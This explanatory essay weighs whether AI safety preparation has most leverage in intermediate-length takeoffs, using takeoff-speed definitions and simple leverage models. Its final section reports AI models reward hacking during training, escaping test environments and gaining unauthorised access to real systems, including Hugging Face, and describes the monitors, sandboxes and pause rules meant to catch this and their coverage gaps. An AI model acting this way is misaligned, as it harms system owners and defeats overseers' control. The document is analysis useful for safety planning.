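# Does AI safety preparation matter most if takeoff takes months to a few years?

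## What takeoff speed, preparation and leverage mean, and where the argument began

In writing about AI safety, takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human experts, or that automates AI research, to AI that far surpasses those experts. Authors disagree about whether it would take an afternoon or a century. Preparation includes alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), laws, emergency plans, trained officials and reserved computing power. Which preparations are useful now depends partly on how much time there will be later.

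According to one argument, preparation matters most if takeoff lasts from a few months to about three years. Suppose a government trains a team of inspectors who need a month to get inside an AI company and understand its systems. If takeoff lasts three days, it ends before they can do their job. If it lasts thirty years, the government would notice the need and hire inspectors anyway, so training them early gains little. If it lasts a year, the trained inspectors have time to do their job, while a government that began hiring only when trouble appeared would lose much of the year. No single paper contains the whole argument. Its parts come from a 2014 exchange about takeoff speeds, later work on using AI systems as researchers during takeoff, and papers published in 2025 and 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

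### The terms

A fast takeoff is a short one, and an intermediate takeoff lasts from a few months to about three years. People easily confuse the length of a takeoff with the timeline, which is the time from now until takeoff begins, because "AI is coming fast" can mean that either is short. If a takeoff starts in 2028 and lasts ten years, the timeline is short but the takeoff is long. Someone who begins work in 2026 would have about two years to prepare and then ten more to correct mistakes. If the takeoff instead starts in 2045 and lasts a month, the timeline is long and the takeoff is short, so the same person would have nineteen years to prepare but only a month to correct mistakes once it begins.

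A slower takeoff and a later one also bring different benefits. According to *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher Leverage*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a slow takeoff gives institutions more warning of problems and better access to AI help in solving them. A late takeoff, starting in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, allows eight to eighteen extra years of progress in science, philosophy and mathematics beforehand.

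Preparation is any work done before takeoff to make it go better. One kind is readiness, which is preparation for use during takeoff, such as plans, warning thresholds, trained staff and access to computing power. Another is long-run research, such as a foundational theory of alignment, which isn't expected to produce results for many years. Improvisation is what governments, companies and researchers work out during takeoff without having prepared. In the example, hiring the inspectors before takeoff is readiness, and hiring them only when the government sees the need is improvisation.

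The window is the part of takeoff in which people can see what is happening and can still change the outcome. It may be much shorter than the takeoff. If a company keeps the first eighteen months of a two-year takeoff secret, outsiders have a window of six months at most, and less if the company's systems are by then beyond anyone's control. A plan needs a long enough window, and the length of the takeoff is only a rough guide to the length of the window.

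Leverage is how much one more unit of work done now improves the outcome, given a particular scenario. This is close to the definition in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which splits the case for working on a scenario into the scenario's probability and the expected impact of a strategy if the scenario occurs, and calls the second part leverage. Leverage excludes probability, so someone can agree that preparation would do the most good in a two-day takeoff but decline to prepare for one because it seems so unlikely. The value of a unit of work aimed at scenario *i* is *p_i* × *L_i*, where *p_i* is the scenario's probability and *L_i* is the work's leverage if the scenario occurs, and the claim about intermediate takeoffs is about *L_i*.

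### Two scales for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a widely used scale in his 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that greatly surpasses people's. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the book's fourth chapter, reports it, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom started his clock at human-level machine intelligence and stopped it at radical superintelligence. He modelled the speed of the passage as a ratio:

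rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected this effort to grow once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and researchers and the AI itself would begin to contribute. He expected recalcitrance to fall, or at least not to rise much, so he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

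He linked each class of takeoff to the responses it would allow. A takeoff lasting decades would give people time to adapt. Of a fast takeoff, *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the same chapter, quotes him as saying, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." People would then have no time to respond, and humanity's fate would rest on preparations already in place. This leaves open how many preparations can work if nobody notices in time to use them, though taken alone it might seem a reason to prepare above all for the fastest takeoffs, since nothing else could help there.

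In the same year, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) divided takeoff speeds differently in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*. They defined the speed of takeoff as the time between near human-level AI and AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They used only two categories, a fast takeoff that might take days to months and a slow one that might take years or decades.

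| Takeoff length | On Bostrom's scale | On Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | fast | fast |
| Three weeks | between fast and moderate | fast |
| Six months | moderate | fast |
| Three years | moderate | slow |
| Thirty years | slow | slow |

A six-month takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. Two people who expect a six-month takeoff and think it is the one to prepare for can therefore seem to disagree, because one calls for work on moderate takeoffs and the other for work on fast ones. Usage still varies. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reserves "fast" for dramatic gains over days or even hours.

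Some of the disagreement remains even after the terms are translated, though. Intermediate takeoffs, which last from a few months to about three years, are split between Cotton-Barratt and Ord's two classes, and their fast class includes both a two-day takeoff and a six-month one. The argument for intermediate takeoffs depends on separating those two cases, since a team of inspectors that needs a month would be useless in a two-day takeoff but valuable in a six-month one. On that argument, advice to "focus on fast takeoffs" is sound only if the speaker means takeoffs that last months rather than days.

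Cotton-Barratt and Ord also allow an alternative end point for takeoff, when AI systems do almost all economically productive work. Hospitals, factories and building sites change more slowly than software, so this could happen years after AI had surpassed people in ability. The same takeoff could therefore count as fast or slow depending on which end point is used.

### The 2014 exchange

Cotton-Barratt and Ord posted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 August 2014. They had noticed that people argued at length about which takeoff speed was more likely but said much less about which was better, or what followed from that. They preferred a slow takeoff.

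Part of the reason was that nobody knows quite what form advanced AI will take, so specific safety work today may not help with the problem that eventually arises. During a slow takeoff, researchers could study the actual systems, which could make their work several times more valuable. The authors gave more weight to the amount of work. In a slow takeoff, concern would spread through society until support for safety work matched or exceeded support for work on climate change, and the total amount of work might grow to hundreds of times what had gone before. They granted that some research has to be done in sequence, so a thousand people working for one year cannot replace ten people working for a hundred. But they thought the quantity of good work would outweigh this, and a slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential research.

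They also thought, with less confidence, that a slow takeoff would probably leave many actors with powerful AI, since developers would license copies and competitors would have time to catch up. That might preserve something like the existing balance of power, and it would make the world less exposed to a single failure, including a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. They did not claim that such a world would be better overall.

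They concluded that people who can influence the speed of takeoff should push for a slow one, but that technical safety researchers should assume a fast one. They reasoned that far less safety work will get done in a fast takeoff, so each extra piece will count for more. They described such research as a hedge against an outcome they hoped to avoid.

A little algebra, which is not in the essay, shows why both can hold. Let *p* be the probability of a fast takeoff, and let *V_f* and *V_s* be the value of the future after a fast and a slow takeoff. The expected value is then

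*E* = *p* × *V_f* + (1 − *p*) × *V_s*

Safety research raises *V_f* or *V_s*, and if it raises *V_f* by much more, researchers should work as though the takeoff will be fast. Strategy can also change *p*, and lowering *p* adds value in proportion to the difference between *V_s* and *V_f*. A strategist who assumes a fast takeoff has set *p* to 1 and so will overlook any gain from lowering it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against this mistake, and they thought the AI safety community had absorbed the advice about research better than the advice about strategy.

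Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated the tension with neuromorphic AI, meaning AI modelled on the brain. Safety advocates had argued against building it because it would be hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But because such a system is hard to understand, it would also be hard for the system to redesign itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic route, since a slow takeoff looked so much better. They also worried that publicity about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design, might encourage someone to build a self-improving system and so cause a fast takeoff.

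A commenter replying in the same thread came to a different view of where to work. He was very probably Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, since the reply links to Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* and shares its outlook. He thought a fast takeoff too unlikely to justify focusing on it, though worth some exploration. People who shaped society's approach to a slow takeoff early might have a first-mover advantage, and if slow takeoffs were probable enough, that could matter more than anything done for the fast case. He added that takeoff speeds lie on a spectrum, and that the best focus might be a takeoff over a few years. He thought a takeoff over months, days or hours "pretty improbable".

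The proposal to concentrate on takeoffs of a few years is as old as the essay it answers, but the original argument for it differed from the modern one. Tomasik appealed to probability and to the benefit of being early. Neither he nor anyone else in the thread said that a very short takeoff would leave people no time to use what they had prepared. Both sides did hold something like the modern claim about slow takeoffs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a large influx of new work in a slow takeoff, and Tomasik had written in May 2014 that early work on AI policy had value but not astronomical value, "in part because society will pick up the slack" as the subject became prominent.

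In the same essay, Tomasik questioned whether length is the right variable. He regarded the distinction between hard and soft takeoffs (roughly, a single project racing ahead versus society as a whole changing together) as a matter of degree, and for practical purposes cared more about who would control the outcome. If a few developers would, he thought altruists should try to influence a small core of experts, or their corporate and military leaders. Governance and public debate would matter more if society at large had control. Longer takeoffs tend to leave control with society at large, but a government could take over AI development and keep a takeoff of several years secret.

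The reply was answered, apparently by Cotton-Barratt, who argued that the choice depends on the relative leverage and likelihood of each case and planned a more quantitative analysis. The size of the leverage gap matters a great deal. If, for example, a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much safety work as a fast one, and each doubling of the total buys the same improvement, then an extra unit of work does a hundred times as much good in the fast case. Research aimed at fast takeoffs is then the better choice whenever their probability exceeds about 1 per cent. If the gap in leverage is only threefold, the probability has to exceed 25 per cent. Someone who shared Tomasik's doubts about fast takeoffs could accept the research advice if the gap is the larger one and reject it if the gap is the smaller.

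In February 2017 another reader asked Cotton-Barratt and Ord whether the claim that extra work counts for more in a fast takeoff depends on how likely success is in each scenario. The reader linked to a curve of the chances of success, apparently S-shaped, which is flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty. On such a curve, one more unit of work achieves almost nothing in a scenario with very little total effort, and achieves the most in scenarios with moderate effort.

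The response in the thread conceded a modest adjustment. The writer thought nobody had robust arguments about how hard the problem was, and so favoured a broad spread of possible difficulties. The curve was plausible if its horizontal axis was logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the work by the same amount. On that scale, ten extra units double the work of a field that has done ten, but add only 1% to the work of a field that has done a thousand. Leverage would then probably be higher towards the left of the curve than in its middle. The writer thought that believing in the curve on an ordinary scale would require a very good understanding of the problem and justified confidence in it. This is a fair reply about research that adds to a growing stock of knowledge, but it is weaker for the inspectors, who either have their month or do not. A broad spread of opinion about how hard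 alignment is does not help them.

### Where the clock starts

In 2014, writers mostly measured takeoff from when AI reaches roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks. The modern debate usually starts the clock when AI automates AI research, whatever else AI can do by then. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the trigger is AI that can meaningfully substitute for human research labour, which would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, framed the central question in a comment on the forum LessWrong as whether doubling cognitive effort more than doubles output once AI has automated AI research and development. If it does, better AI supplies more effort, which produces still better AI, and progress speeds up for a time. Otherwise, automation gives a single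 boost and the acceleration fades.

Bostrom's "crossover" is an earlier form of the idea. It is the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show why a useful tool can fall far short of crossover. If Google makes its search 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its time, and its next improvements arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly everything for its staff, a 10 per cent improvement across the board would make the staff close to 10 per cent more productive, and the feedback would start to become noticeable.

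The researcher Tom Davidson measures takeoff speed another way. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, his model covers the time between AI that could automate 20 per cent of jobs and AI that could automate all of them. Here "could" means that the AI is capable enough in principle, whether or not any company uses it.

The choice of clock can change the length of a takeoff by years. Suppose AI can do a fifth of all jobs in January 2027, automates AI research in January 2030, matches human experts in every field and can do every job in January 2031, and is far beyond them by April 2031. The takeoff lasts four years by Davidson's clock, fifteen months by the modern one, and three months by Bostrom's. A claim that a three-month takeoff leaves no time to use a plan therefore needs to specify which event the three months follow. In this example, a company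 that had automated its research would have had a year's warning before Bostrom's three months began, and the inspectors could have used that year if the company had told anyone.

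## When two opposing effects produce a peak: a simple model

Whichever event marks the start of takeoff, the argument that preparation matters most in intermediate takeoffs depends on how usable preparation is and how much people need it. As takeoff gets longer, usability rises because people have more time to apply their preparation, but need falls because they also have more time to improvise. Preparation changes the outcome only if people can use it and would have failed without it.

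Let *T* be the length of takeoff in months, *U*(*T*) the chance that people can use a piece of preparation in a takeoff of that length, and *N*(*T*) the chance that the problem would remain unsolved without it. Leverage is then proportional to the product:

*L*(*T*) = *U*(*T*) × *N*(*T*)

*L* runs from 0 to 1. If officials have a 60 per cent chance of being able to use a plan in a six-month takeoff, and there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody would otherwise solve the problem, *L* is 0.48. In a ten-year takeoff, they might be certain to be able to use the plan but have only a 5 per cent chance of needing it, so *L* would be 0.05. These numbers, like all the values of *U* and *N* below, are invented to illustrate the argument.

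Usability falls towards zero in short takeoffs if, as Bostrom feared, nobody notices anything until it is too late. Need falls in long takeoffs because, according to *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, many aspects of the alignment problem would by then have shown up as faults in weaker systems that don't threaten humanity's survival. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who already worry about it would do most of the research.

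### Finding the peak

The simplest curves with the right shape are exponentials. Suppose that a plan not yet in use has the same chance of coming into use in every month of takeoff, and that this takes *a* months on average. Suppose also that improvisation has the same chance of solving the problem in every month, and takes *b* months on average. Then

*U*(*T*) = 1 − e^(−*T*/*a*)

*N*(*T*) = e^(−*T*/*b*)

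*L*(*T*) = (1 − e^(−*T*/*a*)) · e^(−*T*/*b*)

With *a* = 6 and *b* = 36, usability is 15 per cent in a one-month takeoff, 63 per cent in a six-month one and 86 per cent in a year-long one. The chance that nobody has improvised a solution is still 37 per cent after three years of takeoff.

Making takeoff slightly longer raises *U* and lowers *N*. The peak comes where the gain from one exactly cancels the loss from the other, so the derivative of *L* is zero:

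(1/*a*) · e^(−*T*/*a*) · e^(−*T*/*b*) − (1/*b*) · (1 − e^(−*T*/*a*)) · e^(−*T*/*b*) = 0

Every term contains e^(−*T*/*b*), which is never zero, so it can be divided out:

(1/*a*) · e^(−*T*/*a*) = (1/*b*) · (1 − e^(−*T*/*a*))

Multiplying both sides by *ab* and collecting the exponentials gives e^(−*T*/*a*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Taking logarithms then gives the length at which leverage is greatest:

*T** = *a* · ln(1 + *b*/*a*)

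With *a* = 6 and *b* = 36, this is 6 × ln 7, or about 11.7 months. Usability there is 6/7 and need is 0.72, so *L* is about 0.62. In a one-month takeoff, *L* is 0.15, because people would probably have no chance to use what they had prepared. In a ten-year takeoff, it is 0.04, because somebody would almost certainly have solved the problem anyway. Leverage stays above half its peak for takeoffs lasting from about two and a half months to three and a half years.

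That range is close to what people usually mean by an intermediate takeoff, but the match isn't evidence for the argument, because other guesses for *a* and *b* would shift the range.

| Months for preparation to come into use (*a*) | Months for improvisation to succeed (*b*) | Takeoff length with most leverage | *L* at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3.6 months | 0.88 |
| 6 | 12 | 6.6 months | 0.38 |
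| 6 | 36 | 11.7 months | 0.62 |
| 6 | 120 | 18.3 months | 0.82 |
| 24 | 36 | 22.0 months | 0.33 |

The position of the peak is fairly insensitive to the model's parameters. Raising *b* tenfold, from one year to ten, moves it only from 6.6 months to 18.3. The peak also can't come later than *b*, because ln(1 + *x*) is always less than *x*. If improvisation takes three years on average, the peak falls between three months and three years for any preparation that takes more than about three and a half weeks to come into use. The height of the peak varies much more. Preparation that takes two years to come into use still has its peak at an intermediate takeoff length, but *L* there is only 0.33.

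Some preparation has a fixed set-up time instead of a steady monthly chance of coming into use. The inspectors who need a month, for example, can't be used until the takeoff has lasted that long. With *b* still at 36, their leverage jumps from zero to 0.97 at one month and then declines. For a law that takes a year to put into force, *L* would peak at 0.72, at one year. So the leverage of different preparations peaks at different takeoff lengths, and "intermediate takeoffs" covers a range of them.

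Multiplying *U* by *N* also treats them as independent, and they may not be. If a company keeps its takeoff secret, officials can't use their plans and outsiders can't improvise. Preparation would then tend to be unusable when people need it most, and the product would overstate leverage. The error is small near the peak. In a twelve-month takeoff *U* is 0.86 and *N* is 0.72, and even if improvisation fails in every case where preparation is unusable, *L* falls only from 0.62 to 0.58.

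### Where the peak weakens or disappears

The product has a peak in the middle because *U* starts at zero and *N* eventually falls to zero. Both are strong assumptions.

Some preparation may need no window at all. A safety method that a company has already built into its systems works on the first day of takeoff, whether or not anybody notices that takeoff has begun. Let *f* be the share of preparation like this. Usability is then *f* in a takeoff of zero length and rises from there:

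*L*(*T*) = (1 − (1 − *f*) · e^(−*T*/*a*)) · e^(−*T*/*b*)

The same steps as before put the peak at

*T** = *a* · ln[(1 − *f*)(1 + *b*/*a*)]

This is positive only if (1 − *f*)(1 + *b*/*a*) is greater than 1, which means that *f* must be less than *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 6 and *b* = 36, the limit is 86 per cent. If *f* is above this limit, leverage is greatest in the shortest takeoffs and falls steadily as takeoff gets longer, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded for technical research.

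The peak is less robust than the limit of 86 per cent suggests. At *f* = 0.5 it moves to about 7.5 months, where *L* is 0.70, but *L* is already 0.5 in an instantaneous takeoff. At *f* = 0.8 the peak is at about two months, where *L* is 0.81, compared with 0.80 in an instantaneous takeoff. That difference is too small to guide the choice of what to work on.

Improvisation may also have a ceiling. Some problems might stay unsolved however long takeoff lasts, perhaps because nobody with the power to solve them wants to, or because they need basic research that no one started. If improvisation can solve at most half of the problem, need falls only to 0.5:

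*N*(*T*) = 0.5 + 0.5 · e^(−*T*/*b*)

The equation for the peak now has to be solved numerically, which puts the peak at about 17 months, with *L* at 0.76. Leverage in a ten-year takeoff is 0.52 instead of 0.04. If improvisation could solve none of the problem, *N* would stay at 1 and leverage would rise with every extra month, so there would be no peak.

| Takeoff length | Basic model | Half of preparation needs no window | Improvisation solves at most half | Both changes |
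|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 month | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 3 months | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 3 years | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10 years | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With both changes, leverage again peaks at a takeoff of about a year, but the peak is much flatter. A year-long takeoff now has about one and a half times the leverage of a ten-year one, compared with about seventeen times in the basic model. Anyone who thinks a ten-year takeoff is twice as likely as a year-long one should therefore prepare for the ten-year one. How useful the argument is for deciding what to prepare for depends more on how far leverage falls for shorter and longer takeoffs than on exactly where it peaks.

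### The logistic success curve

A peak can also arise without any assumption about usability. Let *p* be the chance that takeoff goes well, and suppose that a unit of work multiplies the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), by a fixed factor. On a logarithmic scale each unit then adds the same amount to the odds, whatever they were before. Writing *x* for the log-odds,

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

d*p*/d*x* = *p*(1 − *p*)

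A small gain in log-odds therefore raises the chance of success by *p*(1 − *p*) times that gain. The multiplier is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50 per cent, 0.09 when it is 10 or 90 per cent, and about 0.01 when it is 1 or 99 per cent. The graph of *p* against *x* is the S-shaped logistic curve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this early on in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a November 2017 dialogue. Amber, who has invested in a company that builds trading drones, asks Coral, a security expert, to give its careless leader a few tips. She argues that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent would be valuable. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold,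 to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to zero. A project with a 15 per cent chance is on the part of the curve where it makes sense to look for improvements. The same fivefold gain in odds would raise its chance to about 47 per cent.

The curve implies that preparation matters most for takeoffs of intermediate length, such as a year, only if fast takeoffs are nearly lost, slow ones are nearly safe and those in between have close to even odds. Two people can agree that longer takeoffs are safer and still disagree about which to work on. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of success at 50 per cent in a takeoff of days, 80 per cent in one of a year and 95 per cent in one of a decade. The multipliers are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.05, so the optimist should work on the fastest takeoffs. A pessimist who puts the same chances at 1, 10 and 50 per cent gets multipliers of 0.01, 0.09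 and 0.25, and should work on the slowest.

There is also reason to doubt that slow takeoffs are nearly safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and includes two sources of catastrophe. One is training a stronger model with unknown properties, a danger that depends on how much capability grows. The other is having a capable model in use, a danger that accrues every month. Safety research lowers both, but a longer takeoff means more months of exposure to the second. At a constant danger of 1 per cent a month, the risk would be 17 per cent over 18 months and 70 per cent over ten years. Unless safety knowledge grows fast enough to lower the monthly danger, slow takeoffs would not be on the flat upper part of the curve, and work on them could have high leverage.

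Uncertainty about how hard alignment is also lowers the peak. Suppose two people each give a year-long takeoff a 50 per cent chance of success. The first knows the problem is finely balanced. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard, with a 10 per cent chance of success, or easy, with a 90 per cent chance. The multiplier is 0.25 for the first person and 0.09 for the second, because both of the second person's possibilities lie on flat parts of the curve.

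### Effort on a logarithmic scale

The logistic curve assumes that each unit of work raises the log-odds by the same amount, however much work a field has already done. In the 2017 exchange under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, the person replying favoured a logarithmic scale of effort instead, which would probably put the greatest marginal impact towards the left of the curve.

Cotton-Barratt had already worked out a basis for this view in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He treated a problem as having a threshold *D*, which is the amount of resources that solves it completely, with anything less achieving nothing. For a research question nobody may know *D* even to within a factor of ten. He proposed treating every order of magnitude between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y* as equally likely. If *z* is the total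 spent, the chance of success is then

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Each doubling of *z* adds the same amount to the chance of success, and one more unit adds 1/(*z* · ln(*y*/*x*)). If the plausible range runs from 10 to 10,000 person-years, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. An extra person-year adds about 1.4 points when the field has done 10 person-years and about 0.014 points when it has done 1,000. If slower takeoffs bring more total work, leverage within the plausible range is greatest in the fastest takeoff and falls as takeoff slows, so there is no peak in the middle.

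The S-curve on a logarithmic axis lies between this result and the ordinary logistic curve, and a little more algebra, which is not in the thread, shows where. Let *W* be the total effort, *K* the effort that gives even odds, and let the odds of success be (*W*/*K*)^*m*, so that doubling the effort multiplies the odds by 2^*m*. An extra unit of effort then raises the chance of success by

*m* · *p*(1 − *p*) / *W*

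The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is greatest at even odds, and the factor 1/*W* is greatest where little work has happened. Setting the derivative with respect to *W* to zero gives the chance of success at which extra work counts most:

*p* = ½ · (1 − 1/*m*)

If doubling the effort doubles the odds of success (*m* = 1), extra work counts most where the chance of success is zero, which means where the least work has been done. If doubling the effort quadruples the odds (*m* = 2), extra work counts most where the chance of success is 25 per cent. That figure is 37.5 per cent at *m* = 4 and approaches 50 per cent as *m* grows.

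So the reply was right that the greatest impact lies to the left of the middle, but how far left depends on *m*. Suppose a 50% chance of success takes 100 units of work, and that 10 units get done in a fast takeoff and 100 in an intermediate one. With *m* = 1, an extra unit raises the chance of success by 0.83 percentage points in the fast takeoff and 0.25 in the intermediate one. With *m* = 2, it adds 0.20 points in the fast takeoff and 0.50 in the intermediate one. Changing only *m*, which sets how sharply effort affects the odds, therefore reverses the advice. The argument for intermediate takeoffs needs success to depend on effort rather steeply, and according to the reply, nobody has good grounds for such a precise belief about the problem.

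The Global Priorities Project described an exception that helps the argument. A task might have one part of unknown difficulty and another that always takes 1,000 units. Fewer than 1,000 units can't succeed, and much of the probability of success may lie just above that figure. The inspectors' month is a fixed requirement of this kind. Emergency planning has many of these, while alignment theory has fewer that anyone can name in advance. A peak in the middle is therefore easier to defend for readiness than for research of unknown difficulty.

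*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) gives a related warning. On the same model, the chance that extra effort turns failure into success on an all-or-nothing problem is inversely proportional to the width of the uncertainty about its difficulty, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude instead of two, the same extra work is half as likely to make the difference, provided that the work already expected falls inside both ranges. Someone who says that year-long takeoffs are just short of enough safety work, and that a push now would close the gap, has assumed that they know how much work is enough.

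Cotton-Barratt replied that a single estimate can also mislead in the other direction. Someone whose best guess is that fast takeoffs are lost even with extra effort will see no value in working on them, although the problem may be easier than they think. He also pointed out that extra work often brings a solution forward rather than deciding whether one ever comes, except where people need the solution by a particular time. A takeoff can create such a deadline. If a mistake during a six-month takeoff would be permanent, a solution in month seven is worthless. In a ten-year takeoff, a problem may do harm for a while without settling the outcome, and preparation that brings the solution forward by two years would prevent two years of that harm. The basic model gives such preparation no value whenever improvisation would eventually have succeeded, so it understates leverage in long takeoffs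 where delay does harm.

### Published models

Existing formal models come close to plotting leverage against takeoff length, but they mostly vary something else. Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) compares risks by when they might arrive. It argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that may come early, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will work on the later risks. It concludes that the field might be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if they are unlikely. The reasoning is like that of his essay with Ord, with an early date in place of a short takeoff, and it does not account for preparation that arrives too late to be used.

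Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* varied the date of human-level AI and the difficulty of making it safe. With a median date of 2030, the best spending schedule beat a constant one by at least 37.6 per cent if the problem was easy, 39.3 per cent if it was medium and 12.3 per cent if it was hard. The logistic curve would lead us to expect a smaller gain on hard problems, but these figures measure the benefit of timing a whole budget well, not of adding one more unit of work.

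Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher Leverage* also finds a peak in the middle, but over the length of timelines rather than of takeoff. It concludes that leverage for reducing the risk of an AI takeover is greatest on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work best aimed at the shorter end and funding at the longer. Part of the calculation multiplies several probabilities to estimate how good the future would be if AI did not seize control. For the two contributors who supplied figures, this estimate was 29 and 54 per cent higher if AI automates its own research in 2035 than if it does so in 2027, and it fell again for 2045. The early estimate is reduced by the risk of extreme concentration of power, and the late one by the growing influence of authoritarian governments. The contributors described some of their inputs as illegible guesses. The advantage of the middle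 scenario is also small enough that a person who could reduce takeover risk 1.5 times as much on short timelines would do about as well to work on those.

Two other papers vary the length of takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares takeoffs of 18 and 36 months. When a project can use a 12-month lead for a pause that lets safety research continue, the pause starts in month 1.5 of the shorter takeoff and month 17.8 of the longer one. A plan written for one length could therefore be badly timed for the other, so how soon preparation becomes useful depends partly on whether planners guessed the length correctly.

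*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months moves the threshold between the two sources only from 63.5 to 60.9 per cent. This doesn't show that takeoff length matters little, because the calculation refits the hazards and the productivity of safety research to the same two targets, 75 and 40 per cent, at both lengths, which excludes any effect a longer takeoff has on those targets. A test of the argument for intermediate takeoffs would have to let the targets vary with takeoff length, and would need estimates of *a* and *b* for particular kinds of preparation. Without those estimates, the twelve-month peak is only a consequence of the numbers chosen for the model.

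## Very fast takeoffs: what preparation can still be used

Judging roughly from real cases, preparations take anywhere from no time to more than three years to put into use. A takeoff of days or weeks may therefore leave time to use some preparations but not others.

A preparation made in advance can still help in a very fast takeoff if there is time to use it, and using it can take much less time than making it. Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024. In an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she described stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as a prime example of something that takes a long time to build, and that AI systems may not be much help in building when the danger arrives. But once a stockpile exists, a hospital can hand out masks the day they are needed.

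### How long each kind takes to use

Security measures that a company has already installed take no time to use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April 2026. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

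Methods already in routine use also need no time to develop. Anthropic checks its models during training for reward hacking, which means earning rewards by tricking the training process instead of doing the task. In February 2026 it saw signs of this in a model called Mythos Preview, went back to a copy saved before the model had learned the behaviour, and lost three days of training. This would have taken far longer if engineers had needed to invent the check first.

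But installed safeguards protect only what they cover. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and Anthropic had largely relied on the configuration of test environments as its only layer of defence. Its security work since April had not covered evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI spent the following weeks extending their monitoring to activities it had not covered. In a takeoff lasting days, such gaps would have stayed open throughout.

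A threshold and response agreed in advance can be used within hours or days. OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the teams on call should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the whole sequence takes about an hour. OpenAI also decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, and by 18 August it had extended the monitoring requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

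How well such a rule would work in a takeoff of days depends on who carries it out. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account staff are expected to order it. Staff may hesitate if a rival is close behind, and they make mistakes even without that pressure. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A newer Anthropic safeguard avoids the delay. When it detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person.

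A pause can also make time for slower preparations. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that this gave the company time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments where it runs models. A threshold that triggers a two-month pause could turn a two-week takeoff into a ten-week one, if the company can still stop its systems and no rival carries on. But a pause may stop safety work too. On 18 August many of OpenAI's Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work due to move first. A company that had built those environments beforehand could have stopped the dangerous work and continued the rest.

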